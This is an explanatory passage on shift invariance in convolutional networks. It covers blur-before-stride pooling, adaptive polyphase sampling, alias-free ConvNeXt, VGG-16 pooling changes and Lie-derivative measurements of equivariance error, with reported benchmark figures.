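Zhang's remedy is to add a blur before each stride. Max-pooling takes the maximum at every position and then keeps only some of the results, and Zhang places the blur between these two steps. For the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), ordinary max-pooling gives (0, 1, 0, 1), and after a shift by one place it gives (1, 1, 1, 1). With the blur, the two outputs are (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are much closer together.

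On ImageNet, the strongest blur raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%. Its accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although one might expect blurring to remove useful detail, and accuracy improved in every other architecture Zhang tested. The largest blur added about 12% to the running time of the VGG network on CIFAR-10.

Blurring does not give exact invariance, because a later ReLU can magnify the remaining differences. In the cyclic example, the filter (1, 1) is itself a blur, so the entries kept by the stride, (0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 2), both add up to 3, and an average over positions would be invariant. But if the layer subtracts 1 from each entry and then applies a ReLU, the results are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which add up to 2 and 1, so the average is no longer invariant.

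### Choosing which samples to keep

Chaman and Dokmanić solve this problem by choosing which entries to keep based on the signal. A stride of 2 can keep either the odd or the even positions. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps whichever set has the larger norm. For (0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0), the options are (0, 3, 0), whose squares sum to 9, and (1, 2, 0), whose squares sum to 5, so the method keeps (0, 3, 0). For the shifted signal, the options are (0, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 0), and it again keeps (0, 3, 0). The method keeps the same values wherever the pattern starts, so the outputs of a ReLU applied afterwards also match.

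In an image, a stride of 2 gives four options instead of two. If the network also uses circular padding and ends with an average over positions, it is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts by whole pixels, except in the rare case where two options have equal norms. Chaman and Dokmanić compared the methods in a ResNet-18 trained without shifted images.

| Sampling method | Consistency, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Consistency, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet |
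|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 90.9% | 92.0% | 80.4% | 64.9% |
| Narrow blur | 95.1% | 93.5% | 84.4% | 67.0% |
| Wide blur | 98.2% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 94.0% | 100% | 67.1% |
| Adaptive with wide blur | 100% | 94.5% | 99.98% | 67.5% |

Adaptive sampling raised consistency on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to only 95.1% when the networks used zero padding and the images were shifted by cropping instead of cyclically. The remaining failures come from the borders, where shifted crops contain slightly different pixels.

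In *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2021) extend the method to networks that reconstruct medical scans, where the output must shift with the input. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed choice of the largest norm with a learned rule.

### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

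Adaptive sampling does not cover shifts by fractions of a pixel, because these change the sampled values themselves. To handle them, *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) removes aliasing from every layer of ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. It replaces ConvNeXt's activation function with a polynomial of degree 2, which at most doubles the highest frequency.

Suppose a feature map has 16 samples, so it can contain waves of up to 8 cycles. The polynomial can produce waves of up to 16 cycles. If the network first resamples the map to 24 points, waves of up to 12 cycles appear correctly, and those between 12 and 16 appear as waves of 8 to 12 cycles. A filter that removes everything above 8 cycles then removes all the aliased waves, and the network can return to 16 samples without further aliasing. No amount of resampling would be enough for a ReLU, because its output has no highest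 frequency.

Michaeli and colleagues prove that their whole network is invariant to cyclic shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel, as long as the shift uses ideal interpolation. In tests, the network also did better than earlier designs under other kinds of shift. They had to change how the network normalises its features, which slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary images.

### A recent test on VGG-16

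Older CNNs are also sensitive to position because their final fully connected layers use separate weights for each position in the last feature map. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, replaced these layers in a pretrained VGG-16 with global average pooling and a single small layer. They tested the modified network on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction, filling the gaps at the edges with copies of the image.

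The average loss of accuracy caused by shifting fell from 9 percentage points to 6. Mean accuracy over all shifts rose from 64% to 66.4%, and the number of trainable weights fell from 5.2 million to 82,000. The most stable version, which also pooled the features at several earlier depths, lost only 5 points, but its mean accuracy was 63.6%. The version with the highest mean accuracy, 67%, lost 9 points, as much as the original.

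In a simple test on MNIST, accuracy still peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling window's width and dropped in between, as in the cyclic example.

### Comparing architectures with the Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the effect of very small transformations in 410 trained image classifiers. Let $T_t$ shift an image by a distance $t$. For a classifier $f$, whose scores should not change, the Lie derivative is the rate at which they do change as the shift begins:

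$$\mathcal L f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\, f(T_t x)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

If a layer's output should move with the image, we shift the output back before taking the derivative $\mathcal L f(x)$. The *local equivariance error* is the average of $\|\mathcal L f(x)\|^2$ over many images, divided by the number of outputs. This error is zero for an exactly invariant classifier.

The measure can also show which layers are responsible. If a network applies $h$ and then $f$, the chain rule gives

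$$\mathcal L(f\circ h)(x) = (\mathcal L f)(h(x)) + J_f\,(\mathcal L h)(x),$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $h(x)$. Each layer's error thus contributes to the total after later layers have enlarged or reduced it. In CNNs, much of the error came from strides and nonlinear functions. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches and so acts like a convolution with a large stride.

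More accurate models had smaller errors. At the same accuracy, Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between CNNs and transformers, although transformers have no comparable built-in symmetry. Two other measures, which used shifts of up to 10 pixels, showed similar trends. Zhang's blur reduced a ResNet-50's error, but larger models, more data and better training methods could reduce it more. Some of these training methods, such as blending pairs of training images, have no obvious connection to shifts.

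The errors were larger on test images than on training images, and largest on medical images unlike anything in the training set. CNNs and transformers showed similar increases. The tolerance a network learns from data therefore weakens as images become less like that data, and ordinary convolution does not prevent this.

Learned tolerance can still be strong when the training data cover the transformation. Gruver and colleagues further trained a transformer, pretrained on a large set of images, on rotated MNIST. Its error was 1.14%, half that of Cohen and Welling's network, though the best network with built-in rotation symmetry reached 0.68%. Because the transformer was pretrained, this result doesn't show that it learns rotations from as few examples as networks with built-in symmetry do.

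### Exact and approximate invariance

The ordinary ResNet-18 assigns different classes to two shifted copies of the same CIFAR-10 image about 9% of the time, yet it classifies 92% of the standard test images correctly. Exact invariance is therefore not necessary for good generalisation. The test images have the same framing as the training images, so the standard test error largely does not measure failures on unusual shifts.

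Exact invariance is not enough for good generalisation either. A network with adaptive sampling is 100% consistent even before training. Chaman and Dokmanić also tested their trained networks on CIFAR-10 images turned upside down. The adaptive network remained perfectly consistent, while the consistency of a network trained on shifted copies fell from 97.8% to 84.9%. But both classified only about 45% of the upside-down images correctly.

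Approximate invariance may still contribute. Blurring and adaptive sampling work differently, yet both raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet by about 2 percentage points, which makes it more plausible that the gain came from their common effect, greater stability under shifts. However, the narrow blur achieved this gain with a consistency of 84.4%, and raising consistency to 100% with adaptive sampling added almost no further accuracy. On CIFAR-10, blurring made Zhang's VGG network more accurate only when it was trained without shifted copies of the images. When it was trained with them, the largest blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8% but slightly lowered accuracy.

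These experiments start from networks that already tolerate most shifts, so they can't show how much accuracy they would lose without that tolerance. Neyshabur's locally connected networks, which don't share weights, come closer to testing this. On CIFAR-10, they kept most of the CNN's advantage over fully connected networks.

Elesedy and Zaidi's identity helps explain why imperfect invariance can be nearly as useful as exact invariance. The extra error in the identity is an average over all shifts, so it can be small even if a few shifts change the output completely. This fits the results of Engstrom and colleagues, who found small losses in accuracy under random shifts and large ones under the worst shift.
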